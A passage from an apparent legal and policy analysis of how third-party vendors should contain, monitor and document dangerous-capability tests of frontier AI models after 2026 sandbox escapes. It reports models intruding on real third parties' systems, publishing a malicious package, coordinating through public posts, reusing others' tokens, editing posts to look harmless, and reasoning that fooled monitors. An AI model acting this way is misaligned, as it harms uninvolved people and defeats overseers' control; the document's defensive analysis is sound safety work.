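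Vendors can also blame a wrong result on limited access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have limited model access, information and time. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Limited access is a strong defence against a claim by the developer, which imposed the limits. It is weaker against a victim's claim, because the vendor could have disclosed the limits in its report or declined the job, but it might still persuade a jury to put more of the fault on the developer.

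A disclaimer is the least predictable defence. In its disclaimer, a vendor could quote the AI Security Institute, which says it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to draw out a model's full abilities. Its contract can probably bind the developer to a similar statement, but the victim never agreed to it, and a court may look at how people actually use the report. UL argued in *Hempstead* that it did not approve designs. Steel called this "straining at words", because UL listed only products that met its standards. In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from using a contract or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

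A specific disclaimer should work better than a general one. "We did not test whether the model can help with biological weapons" gives the reader much more information than "this report is not a certification". UL's representatives told Congress in 1979 that UL gave some products only a limited classification, naming the hazards it had checked and stating that it had not investigated toxicity. A statement of that kind helped UL in *Dekens* because it accurately described the work.

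### Whether liability would improve the reports

Greater liability would give vendors a reason to check their tools and read more transcripts, and would counteract the temptation to please a developer that might hire them again. But the judges in *Marc Rich* had good reason to worry about defensive behaviour, and some existing rules reward it. The inspector in *Grogan* avoided a misrepresentation claim partly because he had said nothing about the railing, so a vendor's lawyer could reasonably conclude that a vague report is safest.

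A vendor also risks much more liability from a false all-clear than from a false alarm. A false alarm mainly harms the developer, whose contract may cap the claim, while a false all-clear could lead to injuries to thousands of people who never agreed to a cap. A vendor that feared lawsuits would therefore tend to call the model dangerous or the test inconclusive when the result was unclear. Some caution is welcome when the danger is a biological weapon, but developers would soon ignore a vendor that found every model dangerous.

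Courts could limit the damage by concentrating on facts the vendor controls, such as how many attempts it made, which version of the model it tested, what tools the model had and whether anyone checked for cheating. A vendor can get these right with ordinary care, and it gains little by being vague about them if its customers insist on seeing them. Its judgement about what the results mean outside the test is much less certain, and it should be liable for that judgement only if no competent evaluator could have reached it on the evidence. UL's experience with asbestos suggests that testers can also respond usefully to uncertainty. UL considered testing hair dryers for loose fibres but could not say how many would be harmful, so it proposed prohibiting asbestos that might escape from them.

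## Containment requirements: isolation, scope and checks before a run

A vendor has good reason to close its test network, since an open one can both harm third parties and spoil a test result. After the 2026 intrusions, several organisations published what they would do differently. Irregular listed its lessons on 14 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had asked its outside testers to commit to a set of practices that it also follows internally. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made three commitments in August. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had carried them out and could resume most of its testing.

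US agencies followed with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The National Security Agency and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the US testing centre at NIST.

The table compares the three organisations involved in the incidents. The institute's column follows its August commitments, and a dash means the organisation's list does not mention the control.

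| Control | Anthropic | AI Security Institute | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by default, with exceptions | Staff must justify it; finer network controls | Sometimes critical; new protocols promised |
| Network check | Before every evaluation | — | Review of the whole test before each run |
| Search for weaknesses | The model tries to escape under supervision | — | A team to challenge security assumptions |
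| Solvable task | Confirmed before a run | Solvable by the intended route | — |
| Scope | In every prompt, as instructions | Limits set in advance | Setup documented with the customer |
| Invented names | — | — | Rechecked continuously |
| Separation between runs | — | — | — |
| Further layers | Scope, checks and live monitoring | Live monitoring | Several layers of detection |

Irregular's list is the least specific. Alan Woodward, the computer scientist who criticised the company's account of the causes, told The Record that the list had no dates, no named people responsible for the changes and no criteria for checking them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Irregular promised a white paper on best practices, and OpenAI said it looked forward to taking part, but Irregular does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

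### One permitted connection

A vendor usually cannot isolate the test environment completely, because the model runs on the developer's computers and the vendor's software has to send it the result of each action and receive its next command. Anthropic therefore permits one outside connection, to the model's API (the interface through which software uses the model). It also wants the API keys, which are the passwords for that interface, kept outside the environment. A model that obtained a key might be able to run more copies of itself unmonitored, which is one of the dangers that NIST, NSA and CISA want testers to guard against. The vendor can keep the key from the model by having a separate program add it to each request after the request leaves the environment.

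Closing the network addresses the failure common to all the intrusions from Irregular's tests. This step is easiest to get wrong when the software starts with the network open. Vercel, a cloud company, sells sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with unrestricted internet access by default. A vendor that forgets to change such a setting leaves the network open, while the same oversight in an environment that starts closed results, at worst, in a test that doesn't work.

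METR's evaluation platform has a "strict" setting that gives a test machine no internet access unless somebody names the hosts it may reach. In one version, the machine has no network card at all, which an auditor can confirm quickly. This causes small technical problems, such as a clock that can drift and a hostname that stops working, but the larger drawback is that the test is less realistic.

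### Checking the network before every run

Anthropic requires vendors to verify the network configuration before each evaluation, but a vendor could read this as a duty only to inspect the settings, which show what the network is supposed to do. LatticeFlow's *Egress Control (Claude Managed Agent)*, an automated check of whether an environment limits outbound traffic to approved destinations, comes with a warning that it does not verify enforcement while the system is running. To verify enforcement, the vendor has to try to connect to an unapproved destination and see whether the attempt fails.

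Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* recommends testing four boundaries: the public internet, private addresses (including those a cloud host uses to manage its machines), approved services, and credentials. It also advises testers to target only outside addresses they administer, so that the check doesn't disturb third parties.

These ideas are enough to turn a vague duty into one that somebody can test. If a contract says only that "the vendor shall isolate the evaluation environment", the parties can argue after an accident about what "isolate" meant, and nothing obliges the vendor to find out beforehand whether it has complied. A better clause might read as follows, though the exact numbers are illustrative:

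1. Before each run, the vendor's software must attempt connections from every machine that the model could come to control, using the settings and permissions that will apply during the run.
2. It must try three internet addresses that the vendor owns, the vendor's internal network, the cloud host's management addresses and the machines used in other runs.
3. It must also try the permitted connection to the model and search the environment for keys.
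4. The environment passes only if the permitted connection works, all the other attempts fail, the vendor's outside servers record no contact and the search finds no keys.
5. A run can start only within ten minutes of a pass. If the check fails or crashes, the run stays blocked.
6. The software must repeat the check after any change to the network and every hour during a run, and end the run if the environment fails.

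The clause covers every machine because two of Anthropic's models got out through machines other than the one they started on. The permitted connection has to work because a machine whose network is down would otherwise pass the check, and might come back online a minute later. The vendor also needs the records from its outside servers, since a message can leave the environment even if no reply comes back.

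If this check takes two minutes and a run lasts 20 hours, it adds less than 0.2 per cent to the run. For 10,000 runs it would use about 333 hours of machine time, but many runs happen at once, so it would barely affect a 48-hour deadline. The first check also does not make the test less realistic, because the model has not started work. The hourly checks might leave traces that the model notices, so the vendor should run them where the model cannot see them, if possible.

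An auditor could repeat the check on a sample of environments, but would learn more by opening a route in an empty environment and seeing whether the software refuses to start a run.

### Letting the model look for weaknesses

A network check finds only the routes someone thought to try. It would probably have missed the unknown flaw that OpenAI's models used to escape before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic addresses this by having the model under test look for weaknesses before the evaluation begins. The model first analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally the exercise takes place inside a second sandbox.

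It is much better to discover a containment flaw by asking a dangerous model to escape than in the middle of an unsupervised run. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, but using AI systems only where a mistake could not harm critical systems.

Containment weaknesses seem common even in well-funded companies. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found several configuration mistakes that its models had used, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

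A short search for flaws gives limited reassurance. Suppose a model finds a flaw in one attempt out of 1,000. Ten independent attempts have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.999¹⁰), and even 1,000 attempts have only a 63 per cent chance. Over an evaluation of 10,000 runs, a model will almost certainly find it. A deliberate search probably has better odds than these, because a model told to look for flaws will probably find them more often than one working on another task. Still, the low odds of a short search explain why Anthropic wants vendors to do this testing "at length" when an evaluation has thousands of runs.

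This control is the hardest to fit into Irregular's turnaround of two or three days, because a search as long as one of Anthropic's intruding runs could use up much of that time. The vendor could search earlier with an older model, but the newest model is most likely to find something new. Developers that want this control will probably have to deliver their models earlier or accept later results.

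An auditor can't judge how good the search was from its records, but could test it by planting a harmless weakness in a copy of the environment and seeing whether the search finds it.

### Making sure the task can be finished

Anthropic says agents often look for other ways to complete a challenge when the target is offline or the task is impossible. Two of its own incidents began when a model could not reach its target. In some of the UK institute's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that it could solve the task only by going outside the intended scope.

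Anthropic asks vendors to confirm that a challenge is "solvable in principle", while the institute is adding checks that a task is solvable by the intended route. The institute's version is better because a task might be solvable in principle only by an act that would be harmful on an open network. Anthropic suspects this was true of the exercise in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package.

Before each evaluation, a vendor could require a script to carry out a known solution inside the closed environment, using only permitted actions, and retrieve the flag. An auditor could watch the script run. An expert may need days to work out the solution to a difficult task, but rerunning the script then takes little work.

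The vendor also has to make sure the task stays solvable. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the target shut down after 24 hours, so a check at the start would have missed the problem. Software should keep testing whether each target is reachable and end the run if one disappears. The vendor should also test the command that lets a model give up, since a fault in Anthropic's software kept Opus 4.6 in a task it was trying to abandon.

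Some real networks have no way in, so a test with only solvable tasks cannot show whether a model will stop when it can't succeed. A vendor that wants to measure this could run impossible tasks separately, under tighter controls. Solvable tasks also don't guarantee good behaviour, since the institute found that in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

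### Scope as an instruction

Anthropic wants every prompt to state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in or out of scope. It also wants vendors to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

The wording matters most when another control has failed. If someone leaves the network open, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and misleads the model.

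When the model has legitimate uses for the internet, its prompt needs rules for going online as well as a list of targets, as the UK institute found after it named its targets but set no such rules. The prompt might permit downloads from two named sites and forbid the model to create accounts, publish anything or contact people.

This control takes little effort, and an auditor can verify it by comparing the prompt with the network rules. In the Irregular tests, Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the network, so neither company's document alone would have shown whether the two matched. A single document that both companies sign before the first run would solve this and fit Irregular's plan to agree on each setup with its customers.

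A prompt with explicit limits is not especially artificial, because security professionals whom companies hire to attack their systems also work under written limits. Criminals don't, however, and a long list of prohibitions may lead the model to infer that it is in a test. A more serious problem is that a model may ignore the limits, as Mythos 5 often did in Anthropic's replays, even when it had read a reminder of the scope only a few turns earlier. A vendor therefore cannot substitute a good prompt for a closed network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise says that the environment must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

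### Names that belong to nobody else

Irregular now recommends rechecking fictional company names before each run, because people keep registering new domains. The first check must also include a domain lookup, which should have caught the name clash.

The vendor can avoid most of the problem by registering each fictional domain itself, which usually costs a few dollars a year. It can also use an ending such as ".test" or ".example", which the internet's naming rules reserve so that nobody can register a domain under it. A reserved ending is free but makes the exercise look artificial, so registration seems better for realistic tests.

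A site can be at risk even if its name does not exactly match the target's. Irregular says one model went to a site whose name was only similar. A vendor can search for close variants, but it cannot list everything a model might mistake for its target.

Software packages need a different check. The package in Mythos 5's exercise did not exist on the public registry, so a search for clashes would have found nothing, yet anyone, including the model, could claim the unused name. The vendor should either reserve such a name on the public registry or supply the package from a private copy of the registry.

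A reasonable pass condition is that the vendor owns every invented domain or gives it a reserved ending, and controls every invented package or account name that a model could otherwise register. An auditor with the list of names could confirm much of this from public records within minutes. The auditor would have to keep the list confidential, because publishing it would reveal the vendor's private tasks.

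### Keeping runs and customers apart

None of the three organisations' lists covers separation between runs, although the lack of it contributed to the UK incident. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

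NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that testers use single-use infrastructure where possible and limit communication between agents to intended channels. With single-use infrastructure, the vendor builds new machines for each run and deletes them afterwards. But the agents in the UK test left their messages on the public internet, where deleting the test machines would not have removed them. A vendor that allows internet access therefore also has to find and remove whatever each run leaves outside the test machines.

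Information left in a sandbox can also compromise secrecy. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how staff put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform to see what it could learn. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. On a shared vendor's platform, one developer's model could learn about a competitor's test from similar traces. A model that works out who is testing it may also behave differently.

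To reduce this risk, the vendor can give each customer separate machines, accounts and keys, and end each person's access when the job ends. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by the UK think tank RUSI, similarly recommends common controls that keep privileges and data to a minimum and set a time limit on access.

An auditor could test the separation between runs and between customers by placing a unique, harmless string in one run's environment, then searching for it from the next run and from another customer's environment. The vendor passes if neither search finds the string. Rebuilding machines takes some computing time, but separation doesn't make the test less realistic. It also improves the measurement, because if one agent uses another's work, the vendor can no longer treat their results as independent attempts.

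### A second barrier

Anthropic admits that it had mostly depended on one safeguard, namely the environment's configuration. When that failed, nothing else reliably stopped the model. The company has since moved its own high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and added software that blocks escape attempts before they take effect. NIST, NSA and CISA want any necessary network traffic to pass through a monitored gateway, which could serve as a second barrier if it denied everything by default.

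The second barrier is useful only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. If each barrier fails in one setup out of 100 and the failures are independent, both fail in one setup out of 10,000. But if a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, such as one template that configures both, both fail in about 11 setups out of 10,000 (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011).

Different people should therefore configure the two barriers, using different software and passwords. Separate organisations can also end up relying on the same software. UK AISI has helped the US testing centre, METR and Apollo Research adopt sandboxing tools from its open-source toolkit. This spreads good practice efficiently, but a flaw in one of those tools could affect several testers at once.

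An auditor can check the second barrier by deliberately opening the inner one, with no model present, and confirming that a harmless connection still fails. The main drawback is delay, because two people have to approve any new connection that a test legitimately needs, which will be annoying on a three-day job.

### Whether realistic tests need the internet

Irregular defends controlled internet access, arguing that scenarios without it "lose fidelity". If a model scores badly only because it could not download a common tool, the developer may underestimate the danger. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may need access but treats them as exceptions. For unreleased Anthropic models, the company and the vendor will decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. The UK institute used to give its hacking tests open internet access by default but now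 requires staff to justify it.

*Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports divided reactions to the institute's incident. Some observers thought it obvious that the models should not have had open access, especially after the Hugging Face attack. Others thought evaluators should not be surprised when models told to hack into systems hacked into real ones.

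Official guidance on realism doesn't resolve the dispute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments' testing bodies, wrote *Best Practice* for outside evaluators. It recommends that tests reflect real conditions "as far as is practical", but leaves tests of agents and the configuration of their sandboxes to other documents.

Irregular's general point is right, but it is a poor defence of the runs that went wrong. OpenAI says Irregular's tests of its models were meant to be isolated. The name-clash exercise, whose intended target was on Irregular's own network, apparently didn't need the internet.

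An attacker may use the internet to read documentation, download tools, set up accounts and servers, or deceive people, and a vendor can handle these uses separately. It can copy documentation and tools into a closed environment in advance. It can also simulate accounts, servers and people, though less convincingly. It has no good reason to let a model deceive real people who have not agreed to take part.

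Several designs allow some network access without leaving it fully open. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes installing the needed software during a trusted setup, then removing network access before the untrusted code runs. It also describes allow-lists, which permit connections to named destinations and block everything else.

| Design | What the model can use | Main cost or remaining risk |
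|---|---|---|
| Install, then close | Tools chosen in advance | The model may need a tool that nobody expected |
| Copied sites and registries | Realistic documentation and software | Copies take work and become outdated |
| Simulated services and people | Accounts, servers and conversations | The model may notice that they are fake |
| Allow-list through a gateway | A few real services | An approved service may have a flaw or accept uploads |
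| Open internet with live blocking | Almost everything | Strangers depend on the monitor |

An approved service on an allow-list can itself be the weak point, as GitLab (2026) points out in its discussion of the Hugging Face attack. Many sites that supply software also let users publish it, so the gateway should allow downloads but block uploads and the creation of new accounts. Copying the files beforehand is safer when the vendor can predict what the model will need.

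Simulated services would have suited several of the 2026 exercises. For example, Mythos 5 could have published its package to a private registry for simulated employees to install, and the vendor could have measured the same ability without exposing anyone. Such a service takes time to build, but a vendor with many customers can reuse it across their evaluations.

A few tests may still need the live internet. For these, Anthropic's condition that the vendor can "reliably detect and halt" a run is a reasonable start, but it needs a numerical standard for reliability. The vendor could stage out-of-scope actions in a closed environment and count how many its monitor stops. If the monitor stops all of 300 varied and independent attempts, the vendor can be about 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of that kind. A real model may still try something that the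 staged attempts did not include.

The monitor should also have to stop the action before it takes effect. Anthropic's internal system does this, but its published practices for outside vendors require only that a monitor alert a human and end the exercise after a violation. That may be too late if the violation is deleting a stranger's account. A vendor that cannot block actions in time should keep the network closed. Its report should state that the model had no internet access, so the developer knows the score may understate what an attacker could do.

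## Monitoring, records and notice to those affected

A closed network can fail without anyone noticing. The intrusions from Irregular's tests went undiscovered for months, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed them. A vendor needs a way to learn of an escape within minutes, and records that show an outsider what the model did.

### Why attack alarms fail in a hacking test

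Security software usually looks for signs of an attack, such as a series of guessed passwords, but in a hacking test the vendor has asked the model to attack. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of the models' legitimate actions. Anthropic found a similar problem when it ran the misuse classifiers from its released models over the transcripts of three incidents. Each classifier flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns, many of them before the model had reached the internet. In public use a single flag is enough to end the session, so a vendor that switched these classifiers on could hardly run a hacking test.

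A more selective detector still has to find very rare events. Anthropic's July search found six intruding runs among 141,006. A detector that caught all six but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless runs would raise about 1,410 false alarms, and only 0.4 per cent of its alerts would be real (6 ÷ 1,416). If a reviewer needed half an hour for each alert, checking them all would take about 700 hours.

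| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 30% |

These figures overstate the detector's performance because they are based on one verdict per run. A monitor meant to stop a model in time has to check every action, and a long run can have more than 1,000. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 63 per cent of harmless runs of 1,000 actions (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

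False alarms are less of a problem when bad runs are common. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, so a detector that caught every bad run and had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would have raised about one false alarm for every ten real ones. But a vendor can't know in advance how common bad runs will be in a given test.

### Watching for connections

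Monitoring is much simpler on a sealed network, because the vendor can check whether any test machine has contacted an address it should not be able to reach. The model can attack its intended target thousands of times without triggering an alarm. The only legitimate outside connection is to the model itself, so there is almost no harmless traffic to mistake for an escape. Most of the remaining false alarms would come from software looking for updates or checking the time, and the vendor can switch those functions off.

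An alarm of this kind should have sounded in January, when Opus 4.6 reached the outside network, but it would have helped only if someone had configured the monitor to treat outside traffic as forbidden. The monitor should also run on separate equipment, because otherwise a setting that opens the network by mistake could disable the alarm.

Searching transcripts is a poor substitute for network logs, which list the connections that machines actually made. A web address can appear in a transcript without the model ever connecting to it. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, a first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, nearly 2 per cent. Claude then had to review those to find the same four incidents.

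Connection alarms are much less useful when the vendor permits internet access. The AI Security Institute caught its agents because one of them used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and Tor traffic stood out. An agent that had used only ordinary websites might have gone unnoticed for longer. When a test allows internet access, the monitor needs the test's scope so that it can check each action against it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, using a monitor that has been given the scope.

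The model's reasoning can mislead the monitor. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. With the reasoning hidden, it flagged about 50 per cent. In the incident involving the internal research model, however, the monitor raised an alert only because the model had written about the harm in its reasoning, and the actions alone raised no flags. A vendor should therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate any alert from either version. This will produce more false alarms, but either version alone would have missed one of the two incidents.

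Anthropic says its newer blocking monitors reliably catch all this behaviour. That is encouraging, but Anthropic built them after the incidents and with such escapes in mind, and the next escape may look different.

### How long detection took

Lowenstein Sandler compared how the testers learned of the summer's incidents. Adding Anthropic's January run gives this picture:

| Incident | Who noticed first | How | Time since the activity began |
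|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, January | Anthropic | Gathering transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| Claude, April | Anthropic | Searching old transcripts | About three months |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Detecting the attack on its own systems | Days |
| UK institute's test | The institute | Alert on Tor traffic | Under four days |

UK AISI did far better than Irregular and its customers. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert on 28 July, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had started on 25 July, so agents had been acting against real people and organisations for up to three days before anyone reviewed it. The institute admits that the alert came from general security monitoring because it had no monitoring for the evaluation itself. It has since added real-time monitoring.

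A technical standard should set separate time limits for noticing and for responding, since the institute was slow to notice but quick to respond. As an illustration, it might require an alarm within a minute of a forbidden connection, an automatic pause within another minute, and a person at the controls within 15 minutes. An auditor could check these limits by making a harmless forbidden connection without warning and timing what follows. Some checks should fall at weekends, since long runs continue when the office is empty and the institute's agents first misbehaved on a Saturday.

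### What the records have to show

After an intrusion, somebody has to establish what the model did and who allowed it. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that any company using AI agents test itself by choosing one important piece of work and checking whether it can answer seven questions about it from the records alone. The questions suit a model test well, but the vendor and the developer will usually each hold only part of the information needed to answer them. The division below is typical, but a contract could change it.

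| What the records must establish | Vendor probably holds | Developer probably holds |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions and limits | The task and the agreed setup | The prompt, if it wrote one |
| The model and its configuration | The version it received | The exact version and the filters removed |
| Credentials and tools used | Accounts and tools in the environment | Use of the keys that give access to the model |
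| Outside systems and people contacted | Network logs | The model's reasoning about them |
| Actions that needed approval | Its own sign-offs | Permission to reduce safeguards |
| Which records somebody can edit | Settings of its own logs | Settings of its own logs |
| What will survive for 90 days | Its deletion rules | Its deletion rules |

Ninety days is too short a time for a vendor to keep records. Under that limit, a vendor would have deleted its records of the January intrusion months before Anthropic found it. Private claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act have a two-year time limit, so two years is a sensible minimum. Storage is not much of an obstacle, because if each run's transcript and network log total 10 megabytes, 10,000 runs need 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

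The model must not be able to alter the records. In the UK test, one agent edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless after somebody challenged them, and considered continuing under a new identity. Lowenstein Sandler concludes that companies should consider independent logs that nobody can change. In a test environment, a machine that the model cannot access should write the log, and the storage should allow new entries but not changes to old ones.

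Staff could also be tempted to alter a log after an accident. After each run, the vendor could send the developer a hash of its log, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone later edited the file, the code would no longer match. The developer could likewise send the vendor a hash of its transcript. Each company could then show that its own records were unaltered, and neither would have to reveal their contents.

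A vendor's contract should require the developer to keep the model's full reasoning, because the vendor may well see only summaries. The institute received only summaries through the developers' ordinary software interfaces, and it warns that these may be less faithful than the original. Anthropic has the full reasoning for its own incidents. Whether a model realised that its target was real could become a major factual dispute, and a summary would be weak evidence of this.

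US litigation rules also require a company to keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses electronic records that nobody can replace, a federal judge can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. A vendor that learns of an intrusion should therefore suspend routine deletion the same day and ask its customers to do the same.

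### The Justice Department's guidance

On 3 December 2026 the Attorney General, Todd Blanche, instructed federal prosecutors to look at such records, in guidance on companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the US government's new official term for AI. The definition is broad, and a vendor that runs a model on its own tasks is presumably using it. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) explains that prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed and decided, what warnings they had, and what the system itself did. One suggested question is whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and companies, which is difficult when a vendor and a developer each hold part of the evidence.

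Under the guidance, prosecutors should also examine whether a company had good reason to choose zero data retention, meaning that the model's provider does not store inputs or outputs. A developer worried about leaks might want its vendor to keep nothing. That could be reasonable if the developer keeps the transcripts and the vendor keeps the network logs, but it would be very hard to defend if neither company could say afterwards which systems the model had entered.

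The US Department of Justice's guidance creates no new duties and does not require any particular method of record-keeping. It also confirms that unexpected behaviour by an AI system is not a crime in itself, so it poses little risk to a vendor that left its network open by mistake. Its main practical effect may be to reward prompt disclosure. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, under the guidance, detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it can strongly support a finding that a company's controls worked. In the department's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), an official also urges companies to monitor the effects of their systems in real time.

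### Telling outsiders and other customers

An outside organization won't know to change its stolen passwords unless it learns of the intrusion. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and contacted the victims the following Monday. The three-day delay made little difference because the intrusions were already weeks or months old. If an alarm detects an intrusion as it happens, however, the same delay could give someone else time to use a password that the model had exposed.

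A useful notice would include the times of the intrusion, the addresses it came from, the accounts and data the model touched, and anything it left behind, such as the remote-control script that the research model installed. The vendor should lock away any data the model copied rather than delete it, because the outsider may need it to prove its loss. Platforms need notice as well. The UK institute worked with GitHub, where its agent had posted malicious code, to remove what the agent had left and warn the users it had contacted.

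US law gives the outsider little right to this information. Data-breach statutes mainly bind the business that holds the personal data, which in these cases is the victim. In California, that business must generally tell affected residents within 30 days of discovering the breach. The law covers an email address combined with a password, for example, but not an email address alone. The EU's data protection law covers any personal data and normally gives the business 72 hours to tell its regulator. Under both laws, the victim's deadline starts only when it learns of the breach, and it may not learn of it unless the vendor or developer that caused the breach tells it.

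Tort law may fill part of the gap. Under section 321 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who realises that their earlier act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm. A vendor whose model had entered a hospital's network could therefore be liable if it did not warn the hospital. But the section does not mention financial loss, so in ordinary cases a technical standard or contract would have to require notice.

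The vendor's other customers also need to know, because their models may have used the same faulty environment. Irregular took two days to notify OpenAI. Its chief executive says it had already closed the network, so the delay probably endangered nobody new, but it left the victims of other developers' models uninformed for longer. The vendor can send a first warning without transcripts or the names of developers or models. If the warning states which environment was at fault, when it was open and which outside addresses the models contacted, each customer can search its own records. A 24-hour deadline for this warning seems realistic. The vendor should also suspend every customer's runs in that environment until it has fixed the fault.

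### Which reporting laws bind a vendor

The main AI laws on incident reporting bind developers, so a vendor that only tests other companies' models has no duty to report under any of them.

| Rule | Who must report | What counts | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Mainly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
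| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including serious harm to property | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

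The Irregular intrusions probably fall outside SB 53, because a model reading a small company's database meets none of the law's criteria. The law covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Its threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

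The EU's definition is broader because it includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and copying the chat histories of people in the EU might qualify. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI reported that its agents had taken over a dormant website and used it to exchange messages. The incident happened in the spring, and a Commission spokesperson would not say when OpenAI reported it. Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice in 2025, so it is bound by Article 55 but not by the Code's fixed deadlines.

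A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't require a company to look for intrusions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* makes this point about the January intrusion, which Anthropic could not have reported before August because it did not know about it. Splitting the work between a developer and a vendor makes the problem worse, because if the vendor finds an intrusion and doesn't tell the developer, the developer's deadline may never start. A contract should therefore require the vendor to review its network logs soon after each run and to tell the developer of any outside contact within 24 hours. That would leave the developer most of the five days that the Code allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

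OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. That wording would cover the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the intrusions from Irregular's tests, where the models mostly used a connection that was already open. A better rule would require notice whenever a model makes unauthorised contact with a third party's system, however it got there.

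US agencies have been slow to settle what counts as an AI incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, proposed dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of AI. An intrusion by a model during a test belongs in the second category, but it looks to the victim like an ordinary hack. The vendor's response team therefore needs both people who understand the model and people who can help the victim secure a server.

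### The EU's exemption for research

Even the EU's reporting duty may not cover these tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exclusion covers the hacking tests, because the models were unreleased, and that the developers therefore had nothing to report under the Act.

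The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to see whether it meets the Act's requirements. The models reached the real world, but a model that leaves a simulation by accident does not fit that definition well.

Article 55 is a better argument against the exemption. It requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use, and that duty would achieve little if it did not cover events before release. The developers could answer that Article 55 binds only the provider of a model already on the market. On that view, the exemption is strongest for a model like Anthropic's internal research model, and much weaker for one the public was already using when its developer learned of the intrusion,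 because the incident is then evidence about a product on sale. The exemption also leaves other EU law in place, so data protection rules could still apply to any personal data the models copied.

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. Under powers that took effect in August, officials can demand technical records, question a company's staff and order changes (JURIST, *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes*, 2026). The Act directs document requests to the developer, but when a test runs in Irregular's environment, Irregular may hold the only complete network logs. A developer whose contract gives it no right to those logs could be unable to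 answer the Commission's questions.

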